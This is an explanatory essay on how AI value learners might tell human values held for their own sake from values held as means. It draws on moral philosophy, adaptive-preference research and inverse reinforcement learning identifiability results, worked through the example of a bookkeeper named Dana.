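# Telling instrumental from terminal human values when AI removes their original function

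## The question and the terms needed to state it

People want some things for their own sake, which writers on AI call terminal values, and other things for their results, which they call instrumental values. Philosophers also call terminal values final or basic, and instrumental values derived. People seldom need to state the distinction in ordinary life, because they usually need the means to get the end. Most people who want to eat, for example, have to earn the money for food. AI makes the distinction more pressing because engineers are building systems that learn what people want by watching what they choose, and those choices reflect both instrumental and terminal values. AI may also come to supply many of the ends without people needing the means.

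Dana, a bookkeeper, works five days a week to pay the rent, saves part of her pay in case she falls ill, and cooks most evenings because restaurants cost too much. If AI systems gave her an income, covered her against illness and bad luck, and provided a good dinner every evening, which of the three activities would she keep? She might quit bookkeeping within a week, still cook on Sundays, and keep saving without quite knowing why. Her current behavior is a poor guide to what she would do, because she now has to do all three.

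### Means, ends and what a learner records

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) describes someone who wants to give penicillin to a sister with pneumonia. That wish depends on what they expect penicillin to do. If they came to believe it would kill her, they would fight just as hard to keep it away from her. Their wish for her to live does not depend on anything further in the same way.

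A person can value something for its own sake and still give it up when other things they care about outweigh it. Yudkowsky imagines that saving the sister would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. The person would then let her die, even though they wanted her life for its own sake. A thing can also be both a means and an end. Dana's cooking may give her both a dinner and an hour she enjoys.

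De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, writes this down as a sum. What an outcome is worth to a person equals its worth in itself plus the difference it makes, by that person's own estimate, to other things they care about. Where only one benefit is at stake, the second part reduces to a product:

instrumental value = (how much the person prefers having the benefit to lacking it) × (how much likelier the person thinks the activity makes it)

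In Yudkowsky's example, the sister survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not. If her survival counts as 1 and her death as 0, the penicillin is worth 0.6. If she had a 0.9 chance of recovering untreated, the penicillin would be worth nothing, though her life would be worth as much as before. AI would similarly reduce the value of Dana's cooking, to the extent that she cooks in order to eat. The open question is how much of her wish to cook would remain when cooking is worth nothing as a way to get food.

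A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want from their behaviour, choices or statements. One widely used method is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the system assumes that people act more or less effectively to get what they want, and infers their wants from their actions. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show why this inference is difficult. Alice's AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. In the second case, the assistant could help her most by finding her a healthier ice cream.

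Researchers describe such cases with three terms. The environment is the set of situations a person can be in, the actions open to them, and what each action leads to. The reward function assigns each situation a number for how much the person wants it for its own sake. Anticipated reward (confusingly, its technical name is the value function) is the total future reward the person expects from a situation. Suppose Dana rates standing in the supermarket queue at −1 and eating the dinner that follows at +5. She queues because she expects a total of 4 from the queue onwards. A learner that mistook the 4 for her reward for queueing would conclude that she likes queueing. The mistake may do little harm while she has to shop for her dinner, but once dinner arrives by itself, an assistant relying on that conclusion might still send her out to queue.

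That last step is difficult because nobody has yet lived in the environment the learner has to make predictions about. De Font-Reaulx calls the general difficulty the value generalization problem. People care about many outcomes that they have never had occasion to act on. Most people would prefer not to have a scorpion in the bedroom, for example, but few have ever done anything that shows it. Statistics about other people's behaviour don't help when the outcome has no precedent. De Font-Reaulx proposes recording why a person wants something as well as what they want. Suppose a system has recorded only that Miriam gets vaccinated against flu. If flu disappears, the system has no grounds to stop booking the injections. If it has also recorded that she gets vaccinated to avoid flu, it can infer that she would no longer care about getting them.

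The remedy, though attractive, relies on people to explain why they want things, and their explanations are unreliable. Yudkowsky compares tracing the origins of one's values to archaeology and expects frequent mistakes. According to the Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value*, an entry in a wiki for AI alignment researchers, nobody knows whether humans have terminal values clearly distinct from their instrumental ones, and philosophers have long disputed this.

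### Three things people call a value's function

The original function of a value is the benefit that first made the thing worth wanting, such as food in the case of work or safety in the case of savings. "Function" has at least three meanings here, and people often slip from one to another when they argue about what humans would want after AI. The evolutionary function is what a trait did for the reproduction of a person's ancestors. The personal origin is how this particular person came to have the value. The believed benefit is what the person now thinks the thing achieves, and only this makes a value instrumental in the person's own mind.

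The liking for sweetness shows how much a preference's evolutionary function can differ from its believed payoff. In ancestral environments, sweetness marked energy-rich foods such as fruit and honey, and, as *Disrupting the Gut–Brain Axis* (2025) recounts, people who liked it had a better chance of surviving when food was uncertain. The liking is present from birth, before anyone knows about calories. Infants respond to sweet tastes with pleased faces and sucking, according to *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* (2025). An adult who knows about calories may order a diet cola precisely because it has almost none.

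Energy may still contribute to the appeal of sweet things. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* (Kowalczyk and Tworowska, 2026) describes a trial that assigned 203 children aged 7 to 11 to a daily drink containing either sugar or calorie-free sweeteners for 18 months. The children liked and wanted the sugared drink slightly more. In rodents, glucose delivered straight to the gut can strengthen a preference for a flavour without any sweet taste in the mouth. But any such effect of energy works through physiology, and the children in the trial did not need to believe anything about energy to be affected. Yudkowsky's *Evolutionary Psychology* (2007) makes the same point about anger, distinguishing its evolutionary cause from its cognitive one. Anger exists because angry ancestors had more children, but a man who has just been punched on the nose is not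 trying to have children, even subconsciously.

An evolutionary explanation of a value is weak evidence about whether the value would survive AI. People in rich countries still like sugar, even though calories there are cheap.

Thrift is a case where personal origin and believed payoff can differ. In *The Great Famine and Household Saving in China*, Chen and de la Rupelle (2016) compared rural households across 122 Chinese counties in 2002, four decades after the famine of 1959–61. They measured the famine's severity in each county by how few of its people were born in the famine years, compared with the years just before. Households in counties one standard deviation worse on this measure saved about five percentage points more of their income, against an average saving rate of 24%. Saving was also higher in harder-hit counties among households whose oldest member was born after 1962 and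 so had never lived through the famine. Chen and de la Rupelle attribute this to survivors teaching their children thrift, and in a 2012 survey people in the harder-hit counties did put more weight on children learning it. Counties may have differed in other ways before the famine, but the estimated effect grew when they used weather shocks and local irrigation campaigns to isolate the famine's effect.

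If this is right, the personal origin of thrift in those younger households is a famine they never saw. That is separate from what they believe saving achieves, which we can't infer from a saving rate. They might be saving for a wedding or in case of illness. They might also just think waste is wrong, in which case they would have no further purpose to name, and the "why" that de Font-Reaulx wants to record would be missing.

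An American study found behavior that looks similar but may have a different motive. In *Scarred Consumption*, Malmendier and Shen (2019) found that people who have lived through more unemployment spend less years later than others with similar income and wealth. An increase of one standard deviation in personal unemployment experience was associated with $937 less spending a year, about 2%. People with more of this experience were also more pessimistic about their future finances, but Malmendier and Shen found no reliable link between it and actual income over the following six years. The data on beliefs and spending come from different surveys, so it is an inference, though a natural one, that pessimism leads these people to spend less. If that is right, they save as a means to security and overestimate how much they need to save.

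An instrumental value depends on what a person believes, whatever the facts are. If AI made Dana secure tomorrow and she went on saving, that would not show that she values saving for its own sake, because she may not believe yet that she is secure.

Paid work pulls all three senses apart. Wages are far too recent to have an evolutionary function of their own, although some of what people get through a job, such as friendship and social status, appears on the Alignment Forum's list of values that once served reproduction and have since become ends. The personal origin of Dana's job is the rent on her first flat. Thirty years later she may believe that the job also gives her company, a standing in the town, and clients who would be in a mess without her. Her work is then still a means in her own mind, but a means to several things, of which rent is only one. An income from AI would remove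 the original function and leave the others in place. If she kept working, that would not show that she valued bookkeeping for itself. (Nor would it show that she had some other use for it, since a motive can outlive every use it had, which the psychologist Gordon Allport called functional autonomy.)

### Free, worthless or impossible

The idea of a function disappearing is also ambiguous. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a shopper drives to the supermarket to buy chocolate. Three different events could end the trip.

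Someone might start leaving chocolate on the shopper's doorstep every morning. The shopper still wants chocolate as much as ever, but driving no longer makes getting it more likely, so the second factor in the product above falls to zero. Only this case counts as removal of function, because the benefit arrives whether or not the person does what used to secure it.

Or the shopper might lose the taste for chocolate. The benefit is then worthless, so this time the first factor is zero. Psychologists create this situation in a laboratory test called outcome devaluation, in which they make a reward unwanted and check whether the action that earned it continues.

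Or the car might break down when there is no other way to get to the shop. The drive is now impossible, but neither factor has changed, and the shopper wants to make the drive just as much as before.

In Yudkowsky's own version, an earthquake destroys the supermarket's chocolate. That case is different again, because driving to the store has become useless but the shopper still has no chocolate. The economic equivalent would be AI that ended wages without replacing the income. People would stop looking for work but need its benefits as much as ever, so their stopping would not reveal anything new about what they value.

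Confusing these events leads to bad inferences. A person has no reason to protect the supply of a benefit that has become worthless, but may have a very good reason to protect the supply of one that has become free, since deliveries can stop. Dana might sensibly keep saving for as long as she thought her new income could be taken away, and her saving would be just as instrumental as it is now. When an activity becomes impossible, the fact that people stop doing it is no evidence about whether they want to, since a man who cannot find work may want it badly.

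AI mainly lets people get benefits without the work that used to produce them. Dana can still cook even if a machine can do it for her. But AI sometimes makes an activity impossible, especially when the activity depends on other people needing it. Dana can keep doing accounts for pleasure after software does them better, but she cannot remain someone her clients depend on once they no longer need her. In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the extreme case, a "post-instrumental" condition in which no practical purpose requires human effort any longer.

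In 2026 the world is far from that limit but has started to move toward it. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports from a nationally representative US survey that workers used generative AI for tasks in a wide range of occupations, though in most of those occupations and tasks fewer than half of workers used it. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), which covers 921 occupations, acknowledges that people may keep a job even when AI can do many of its tasks, because the work needs physical presence, institutions want an accountable human, or customers want to deal with a person.

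The customers' preference raises the same problem as Dana's cooking. They may want a person because people have so far been better at the job, or they may value having a person do it for its own sake. A system that had only observed their choices could not easily distinguish these reasons, but the difference determines whether the preference will last once people are no longer better at the job.

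The first question is which of the things people now want partly out of need they would still want once the need was gone. The second is what anyone could observe, ask or test, before the need disappears, that would count as evidence of the answer.

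## What makes a value derived or basic

To say which of Dana's wants would outlast their usefulness, we first need to know what makes a want basic. Some of the wants most exposed to AI are for things people value neither for what they are in themselves nor for what they lead to. The obvious answer, that people want basic things for what they are in themselves and everything else for what it leads to, leaves these wants out because it treats two distinctions as one.

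### Two distinctions in goodness

Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, an essay first published in 1983, distinguishes how people value a thing from where its goodness comes from. Terminal and instrumental value are ways of valuing a thing, while intrinsic and extrinsic goodness differ in their source. Intrinsic goodness belongs to the thing in itself, and extrinsic goodness comes from outside it, for instance from its history, its rarity or the interest people take in it.

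Korsgaard's example is a mink coat. People who want one won't swap it for a plastic parka, even a warmer one, and they might list it with travel and peace of mind among their lifelong wishes, so they want it as an end. But its value depends on conditions outside the coat itself. Nobody would care about coats if humans didn't feel the cold, and the appeal of mink also depends on economics and symbolism.

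Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, accepts most of this but finds a gap in it. Rudolph values his wedding ring because of its association with his marriage, so he values it for the sake of something else, but not as a tool. Langton therefore reserves "instrumental" for valuing a thing for its effects, which is only one way of valuing it for the sake of something else. If a machine reminded Rudolph of his wife more reliably than the ring does, that would give him no reason to stop wearing the ring.

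### Ends that owe their value to a history

Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, suggests that a thing's value as an end may depend on its usefulness. His example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen's use in the signing is long past, but Kagan thinks destroying it would still make the world worse. If he is right, the pen is valuable for its own sake because of what it was once used to do.

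Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, make a similar case about a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. A sceptic will say that admirers want the dress only to feel connected to her. They reply that the wish for a connection may explain how admirers came to value the dress, even if they don't now value it as a means to that connection. They compare the dress with an untouched wilderness. People can care about such a place even if they could never visit it, so they can't value it only as a means to contact with it.

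These examples are relevant to AI because each describes something that kept its value after it stopped being useful. If Kagan is right, the fact that a thing began as a means is poor evidence that it is still only a means.

Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, denies that any of these objects has final (that is, terminal) value. Tucker argues that if the pen has final value, that is because it was useful, and it was useful only because something else, emancipation, was valuable. These explanations link together, so the pen is valuable because emancipation is. But such explanations are supposed to stop at final value, so the pen doesn't have it. Tucker also denies that the dress has final value, since it would be worth something quite different if Diana had been a villain. Tucker concludes that the pen, the dress and the coat have sentimental value, which exists for particular people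 because of their feelings and is neither value as a means nor value as an end.

The blog post *Final Value and Fitting Attitudes* (2016) gives what seems to be the right reply. Tucker's argument is about why it makes sense to care about the pen, whereas final value is about what kind of care makes sense. Someone can care about the pen itself even if emancipation fully explains why they care. By contrast, the owner of an X-ray showing no broken bone has no reason to care about the image beyond caring about the bone.

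Tucker also concedes more than the argument's conclusion suggests, granting that Diana's admirers may value her dress as more than a means. Tucker denies that the dress is good impartially, apart from anyone's feelings about it. A value learner doesn't need to settle whether it is, because it only has to predict what people will want, and both sides would expect the admirers to go on wanting the dress after it had stopped being useful to them.

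### How the two attitudes differ

If a terminal value can derive from something else, what separates it from an instrumental one? In *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*, Tenen (2022) looks for the difference in the valuer's attitude and begins by rejecting some tempting answers.

One test is willingness to swap. If people want a thing only for its benefits, they should accept anything else that brings the same benefits. Tenen shows that this test errs in both directions, though engineers might like it because it needs only an offer and a choice. For example, Candace has lost a ring that her partner inherited from a grandmother. She wants it back only because it makes her partner happy, yet no other ring will do. Conversely, someone who enjoys a song on the radio for its own sake may be content to hear it a few minutes later instead. Korsgaard's point about the parka relies on the same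 test, so it is suggestive at best.

Emotion doesn't distinguish basic values from derived ones either. The philosopher Gerald Gaus proposed that people have feelings towards their ends but merely judge their means to be efficient. Tenen's counterexample is a driver whose car breaks down again just after a repair. The driver slams the hood and scowls at the car, even though the family has another one they can use to get where they are going.

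On Tenen's own account, the difference lies in people's reasons. A person values a thing for the sake of something else when they are disposed to want it to contribute to that other thing, as a cause or a part of it, and to treat that want as a reason to get, protect or look after the thing. A person values a thing for its own sake when at least some of their reasons for looking after it do not come from wanting it to contribute to anything else.

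Both conditions are needed. A window shopper may long to use what is on display without taking that longing as a reason to buy it, so the second condition isn't met. A student may judge that the library would be the best place to spend the evening but have no wish to go, so the first isn't met. The dispositions matter too. People rarely think about the wiring in their refrigerator, but they still value it as a means, since they would want to fix it if they learned it was faulty.

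A racing cyclist can value a bicycle both as a means and for its own sake. The cyclist maintains it to win races, and also because it is a fine piece of engineering. The work on the chain looks the same for either reason.

Tenen's account draws the line between derived and basic values in a sensible place, but it relies on people's reasons, which an observer can't see. It also fits reflective people best. If Dana kept on saving without quite knowing why, and could not find a reason even when she thought about it, Tenen's definitions might not count saving as either a derived or a basic value of hers.

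### The removal test

Most people would use a thought experiment to tell whether a value is derived or basic. *Testing for intrinsic value, for us as we are* (2023) describes one that sets aside every consideration of good consequences and checks whether what is left is still good. In an earlier and more extreme version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, G. E. Moore asked which things would be good if nothing else existed in the universe.

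To predict what people will want, we need a test about wanting. For something a person wants, we list every benefit they think it brings. We then imagine that the thing makes no difference to any of those benefits, while the thing itself and the person's other ends stay the same. If the person would still want it, they want it at least partly for its own sake; otherwise, they want it only as a means.

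De Font-Reaulx's sum, written out for several benefits, shows what the test is meant to do:

worth of the thing = worth in itself + sum over benefits of [how much the person prefers having the benefit × (chance of it with the thing − chance of it without)]

Every difference in the brackets is zero if the benefits are gone, so that each chance is 0 with or without the thing, or if something else supplies them anyway, so that each chance is 1. In both cases, only the thing's worth in itself remains. In practice it is better to imagine the benefits supplied, because people left without them, like the shopper after the earthquake, still need what they have lost.

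The answer also depends on the activity's drawbacks. Suppose Dana enjoys bookkeeping but dislikes getting up early for it even more. She would quit as soon as she had an income from elsewhere, even though she likes the work for its own sake. We should therefore ask whether she would want the activity if it had no drawbacks.

Even so, *Testing for intrinsic value, for us as we are* argues that ordinary people have an "astonishingly difficult time" completing the test for plausible candidates. Some of the difficulty comes from the test itself.

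### Where the test goes wrong

People often want a thing for two reasons at once. Suppose Dana, a bookkeeper, would keep her job for the pay alone or for her coworkers' company alone. She would stay if she lost either one but leave if she lost both. Someone who removed one benefit at a time would wrongly conclude that neither explains why she works and that she must love bookkeeping. The test avoids this mistake by removing all the benefits together, but that requires a complete list of them. If the list omits a benefit, Dana could stay for that benefit and appear to love the work itself.

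A complete list may not be enough, because summing its items assumes that the whole is worth the sum of its parts. Moore denied this for goodness, in what he called the principle of organic unities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that a person's awareness of a beautiful object could have great value although neither the awareness nor the object had much alone. Wants may behave in the same way. Suppose cooking for nobody is worth 1 to Dana, seeing her friends well fed by a delivery service is worth 3, and feeding them herself is worth 7. The parts add up to 4, so the other 3 comes from the combination. The test measures only what cooking is worth once the friends have eaten anyway, so it gives 1 and misses that 3.

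The failure with the most serious consequences concerns things that people value as ends only under a condition. Korsgaard, quoted by Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, observes that people may choose handsome china and enamelled frying pans partly for their own sakes, but only if they are useful. Kagan's examples include culinary skill. If machines do all the cooking, the owner of a frying pan may stop caring about it, and the test would then wrongly class the pan as a mere tool.

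That "no" is correct as a prediction but can be badly wrong about what the person has lost. Someone who learned to cook only to get dinner loses nothing when dinner is provided for them. Someone who valued the skill for its own sake, but only as long as it fed people, has lost something they valued as an end, and being given dinner does not make up for it. An assistant that relied on the test would conclude that both people had only gained. The wish to be needed may be a want of the second kind.

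One repair is to include the condition in the description of the end. Tucker, in *From an Axiological Standpoint*, imagines a friendship between Linus and Sally that is valuable only if it makes them happy, and argues that the real end is then the happy friendship. Likewise, the cook's end would be a skill that feeds people. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen object to a related move, which turns the value of an object into the value of the fact that it exists. They say this reverses the order of explanation, since the wilderness's existence is valuable because the wilderness is. But a value learner can use the redescription without taking a view on which value explains the other. Its main difficulty is knowing which conditions to include. Dana may never have found out whether she would enjoy feeding people who didn't need her to, because the people she feeds have always needed her to.

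The test also assumes that the valued thing causes the benefit, but it may be part of the benefit. Tenen mentions a cup of sugar that someone values for the sake of a cake. Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* distinguishes ends that are activities from ends that are products separate from the activity. Suppose Dana wants to give her sister a birthday dinner that she has made herself. She dislikes peeling potatoes and does it only for the sake of the dinner. A machine could deliver an identical meal, but Dana would not have made it, so she would keep peeling after the delivery arrived. A tester who had written down "a good dinner" as the benefit would wrongly conclude that she enjoyed peeling.

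Removing a thing's benefits can also change the thing itself. The philosopher Monroe Beardsley, whom Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen discuss, pointed out that the Post Office could destroy the value of a rare stamp by printing a few hundred million more. The collector's stamp would be physically the same, but it would no longer be rare, and the collector wanted a rare one. The problem is even greater for work. Without the pay, the colleagues and the clients who rely on the figures, Dana would be alone in a room keeping accounts for nobody. If she says she wouldn't want that, she is rejecting a different activity from the one she does now.

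### Wants shaped by what was available

Scarcity can also shape a want that is not a means to anything. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster uses the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes, comes to believe they are sour and stops wanting them. Losing the want may spare the fox some frustration, but the fox doesn't avoid grapes in order to feel better. The change happens without a decision, and Elster contrasts it with people deliberately training themselves to want less. Philosophers call the fox's kind of want an adaptive preference.

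Suppose Dana has never been able to afford to travel and says it doesn't appeal to her. She likes quiet holidays at home for their own sake. The removal test would classify this as a terminal value, since there is no further benefit to take away. But she might lose this preference after a year in which she could go anywhere.

The economist Amartya Sen gives a grimmer example. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, a survey in Singur, near Calcutta, asked widows and widowers about their health. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows, whose position was if anything worse. Sen's explanation is that deprived people learn to expect little and complain little. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women in Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water,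 but did not think of their situation as unhealthy until a government programme gave them something to compare it with. A system that learned only from what these women asked for would have greatly underestimated their needs.

Many people find it paternalistic for such a system to discount preferences like these, since it puts someone else's idea of what a person would want in place of what she does want. *The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood, 2005) supports this objection, though its example is advertising. Heathwood holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want for its own sake, provided they still want it when they get it. He says that someone who orders a haircutting gadget after seeing a late-night infomercial, and is still pleased with it after it arrives, is better off for having it, because a bad origin does not by itself make a desire defective.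 By the same reasoning, if Dana is happy at home, the reason she is happy there doesn't matter.

Sen and Nussbaum reply that they want to widen what people are able to do, without making anyone do it. Someone with plenty of food can still fast. This answers only part of the objection, because no one can make every option available at once, and choosing among them requires a view about what is worth having. Nussbaum accepts this and defends a list of central capabilities, which some critics still consider paternalistic.

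Elster objects to how the preference formed, whatever its content. This suggests giving people the option and seeing what they then prefer. But the new preference may be another adaptation. Elster considers people who prefer the city while they live there and the country once they have moved. If their preference reverses whenever they return, they have got used to each place without learning which is better.

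In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader recommends working with people to find out what they want, partly because outsiders misread them. A woman who eats after her husband may think she deserves less. She may also be keeping the goodwill of a family she can't afford to leave, in which case her preference is an ordinary instrumental value and will disappear when she has money of her own.

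Paternalism is a much stronger objection to overriding what someone wants now than to doubting that the want will last. An assistant can respect Dana's request to stay home this summer without assuming that she will still want to stay once travel is free.

| Type of value | What removal of function does to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental only | Ends it | Queueing for food, once dinner arrives by itself |
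| Terminal because of a history | Leaves it in place | Diana's dress |
| Instrumental and terminal at once | Weakens it, by an amount that is hard to know beforehand | The racing bicycle |
| Terminal under a condition of usefulness | May end it, and the person loses something | The enamelled frying pan |
| Part of an end | Leaves it in place, because nothing else can supply that end | Peeling potatoes for a dinner Dana wants to make herself |
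| Adaptive preference | Nothing directly, though it may change once the constraint lifts | Dana's lack of interest in travel |

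## Why behaviour in one environment cannot separate means from ends

A value learner could run the removal test as a calculation, but Dana's behaviour alone would not determine the result. The learner would first infer from her behaviour how much she wants each thing for its own sake, which it could do with inverse reinforcement learning. It would then change its model of the world so that the benefits arrive whatever she does, and compute what she would do in that world. Many reward functions fit her observed behaviour perfectly but imply different choices after this change.

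### From a record of choices to a reward function

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) derives three algorithms for inferring a person's rewards from their behaviour, assuming that the person acts optimally. Copying the behaviour would be simpler, but *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) explains its limits with an argument from the economist Robert Lucas. People adapt their decision rules to their circumstances, so a new policy changes those rules, and a model of only the old rules will predict badly. A system that had inferred Dana's rewards could work out what suited her in the new circumstances.

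The learner starts with the situations and actions in Dana's environment and a long record of what she did. Each entry gives a situation, the action she took and the situation that followed. The learner counts how often she takes each action in each situation (her policy) and how often each action leads to each new situation (the transition probabilities). It then looks for rewards that would make a person behave this way and outputs them as one number for each action in each situation.

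To do this, the learner has to assume something about how people get from rewards to actions, which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a behavioural model. The crudest model is that people always take the best action. Cao and colleagues use a more forgiving one, in which people take every action sometimes but take better actions more often. When there are two actions, the chance of taking one of them depends on its advantage, meaning how much more total reward the person expects from it than from the other:

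chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−advantage/λ))

Here λ measures how erratic the person is. If λ is 1, the person has a 50% chance of choosing an action with an advantage of 0 and a 69% chance of choosing one with an advantage of 0.8. Erratic behaviour helps the learner because how often the person chooses each action shows both which one they prefer and how strongly.

Economists have long used the same model, but they attribute the variation in behaviour to passing circumstances that only the person knows about. Machine learning researchers usually explain it by assuming that the person places some value on varying their behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that no record of behaviour could distinguish these two explanations.

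### One reward function for every guess about the future

Suppose the learner has watched for so long that it knows Dana's policy and the transition probabilities exactly, and that it has the right behavioural model. Cao and colleagues prove that her rewards are still open. Take any policy that gives every action some chance, and assign any anticipated reward at all to each situation. Exactly one reward function fits both:

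f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

- f(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s.
- π(a|s) is how often the person takes action a in situation s, and log is the natural logarithm.
- v(s) is the anticipated reward from situation s onwards.
- γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 by which the person multiplies a reward for each day they have to wait for it.
- T(s′|s,a) is the chance that action a in situation s leads to situation s′, and Σ adds up the results for every possible s′.

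The learner can observe π and T, but it can't observe v, and every choice of v fits the data equally well.

The underlying reason is that choices depend only on how the actions available in one situation compare with each other, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains. Dana can choose between working and resting today, but she can't choose whether she is already secure today, so her choices never show directly what being secure is worth to her. The learner can raise its estimate of that worth by any amount and still fit her choices, as long as it lowers the reward for whatever brings security by a matching amount.

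Cao and colleagues also count the unknowns. With n situations and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The policy gives only k − 1 independent numbers for each situation, because the frequencies have to add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, the anticipated rewards, one per situation. One of the n is harmless, since adding the same constant to every anticipated reward just adds a constant to every reward and changes no choices, but the others can matter a great deal.

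The easiest way to fill in v is to give it the same value everywhere. An action's reward then depends only on how often the person takes it. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods do this implicitly, and so treat the person as someone who never looks ahead. This is a bad default for separating means from ends, because someone who never looks ahead has no instrumental values. Whenever Dana does something as a means, the method will record it as something she likes doing.

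### Dana works or rests

Suppose Dana decides each day whether to work or rest. If she works, the next day is secure, and if she rests, it is needy. Her discount factor γ is 0.9 and λ is 1. The learner finds that she works on 69% of secure days and 69% of needy days.

In reading A, a secure day is worth 2 to her, a needy day is worth 0, and working costs her 1. Working today makes tomorrow secure, which is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to her today. The advantage of working is therefore 1.8 − 1 = 0.8. (Later days make no difference, because tomorrow she will face the same choice with the same consequences whether she is secure or not.)

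In reading B, security is worth nothing to her, but she enjoys working, and a day's work is worth 0.8 to her, so the advantage of working is again 0.8. Under both readings she works on 69% of days, so watching her for longer would not show which is correct.

Now suppose AI makes every day secure, whatever she does. If she was working for security, only the downside of work remains, so the advantage of working is −1 and she works on 27% of days. If she was working because she enjoys it, nothing that matters to her has changed, and she still works on 69% of days.

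There are many more readings than these two. Any worth of security fits her behaviour as long as

liking for work = 0.8 − 0.9 × worth of a secure day

| Worth of a secure day | Liking for work | Days worked now | Days worked once every day is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reading B) | 0.8 | 69% | 69% |
| 0.89 | 0 | 69% | 50% |
| 2 (reading A) | −1 | 69% | 27% |
| 5 | −3.7 | 69% | 2% |

So Dana's behaviour today is compatible with her continuing to work exactly as she does now and with her almost never working again. A learner that allowed for the possibility that she dislikes security could even predict that she would work more.

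### Potential shaping

Readings A and B differ by what researchers call potential shaping. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that engineers can add a reward for moving from one situation to another without changing a machine's best behaviour if that reward is the difference between the values of some function, called the potential, at the two situations. The additions cancel out along any route, so they don't favour one route over another. Any other addition, except one that rescales all the rewards, may change the best behaviour unless the engineer knows more about the environment.

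To get from B to A, write the formula of Cao and colleagues for each reading and subtract. The log terms are the same in both, because the behaviour is the same, so they disappear. What is left is the difference in anticipated reward. Dana expects 2 more from a secure day in reading A than in reading B, and the same from a needy day in both. If v now stands for this difference, then v is 2 on a secure day and 0 on a needy one, which is just the worth of security, and

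reward in A = reward in B + v(today) − 0.9 × v(tomorrow)

| Today | Action | Reward in B | v(today) | 0.9 × v(tomorrow) | Reward in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | Work | 0.8 | 2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Secure | Rest | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Needy | Work | 0.8 | 0 | 1.8 | −1 |
| Needy | Rest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The safety result of Ng and colleagues holds in every environment, but it covers only rewards attached to the move a person actually makes. B attaches the reward to the action, so the result does not cover it, and A and B lead to different behaviour as soon as the environment changes.

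If we start from A and use potential shaping to move the worth of security one day earlier, we get someone who dislikes working by 1 and gains 1.8 whenever the next day is secure. She too would cut back to 27% once security was free, because she would gain the 1.8 either way. To arrive at B, the learner must also credit the 1.8 to working, the means, instead of to the security it brings. That changes nothing as long as work always brings security and rest never does. Skalse and Abate call this step S′-redistribution, which means changing the rewards for an action's possible outcomes while keeping their average the same in the current environment.

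### When the learned reward meets a new environment

Skalse and Abate prove that, for the commonly used models of noisy choice, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. This ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same, because all the reward functions that fit the behaviour rank every policy in the same order. An assistant could therefore plan Dana's week without knowing why she works, as long as her environment did not change.

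This guarantee no longer holds once the transition probabilities change. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies alike, to 1. They prove that reward functions fitting the same behaviour can be at distance 1 in the new environment, even if the change is tiny and affects only one situation.

The theorem is less worrying than it sounds, because it is about the worst case, and for small changes the worst case involves people with very strange preferences. Suppose rest is now followed by a secure day one time in a hundred. Under reading A, Dana still works on about 69% of days. But her past behaviour also fits a reading in which a secure day is worth 500 and working is worth −449.2, and under that reading she would now work on only 2% of days. In practice, learned rewards sometimes carry over to new environments. *Dynamic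 Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites their success in guiding self-driving vehicles through unfamiliar driving environments. But on an unfamiliar road, steering and braking still do what they did before. When an action loses its function, it no longer leads to its main result, and then ordinary preferences, like those in A and B, are enough to produce very different predictions.

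A change in the discount rate can also make behaviour differ between the two readings, and potential shaping alone can cause this, without any S′-redistribution. If Dana became less patient and γ fell to 0.5, the advantage of working under reading A would be 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so she would work on half of all days, compared with 69% under reading B.

The learner can also be wrong about the environment it is watching. Skalse and Abate find that even a mild error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that if a model leaves something out, the learned reward can reflect people's beliefs and constraints. For instance, if the learner's model omits whether the rent is paid, Dana's need to pay it will appear in the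 learned reward as a liking for bookkeeping.

### Larger models and convenient assumptions

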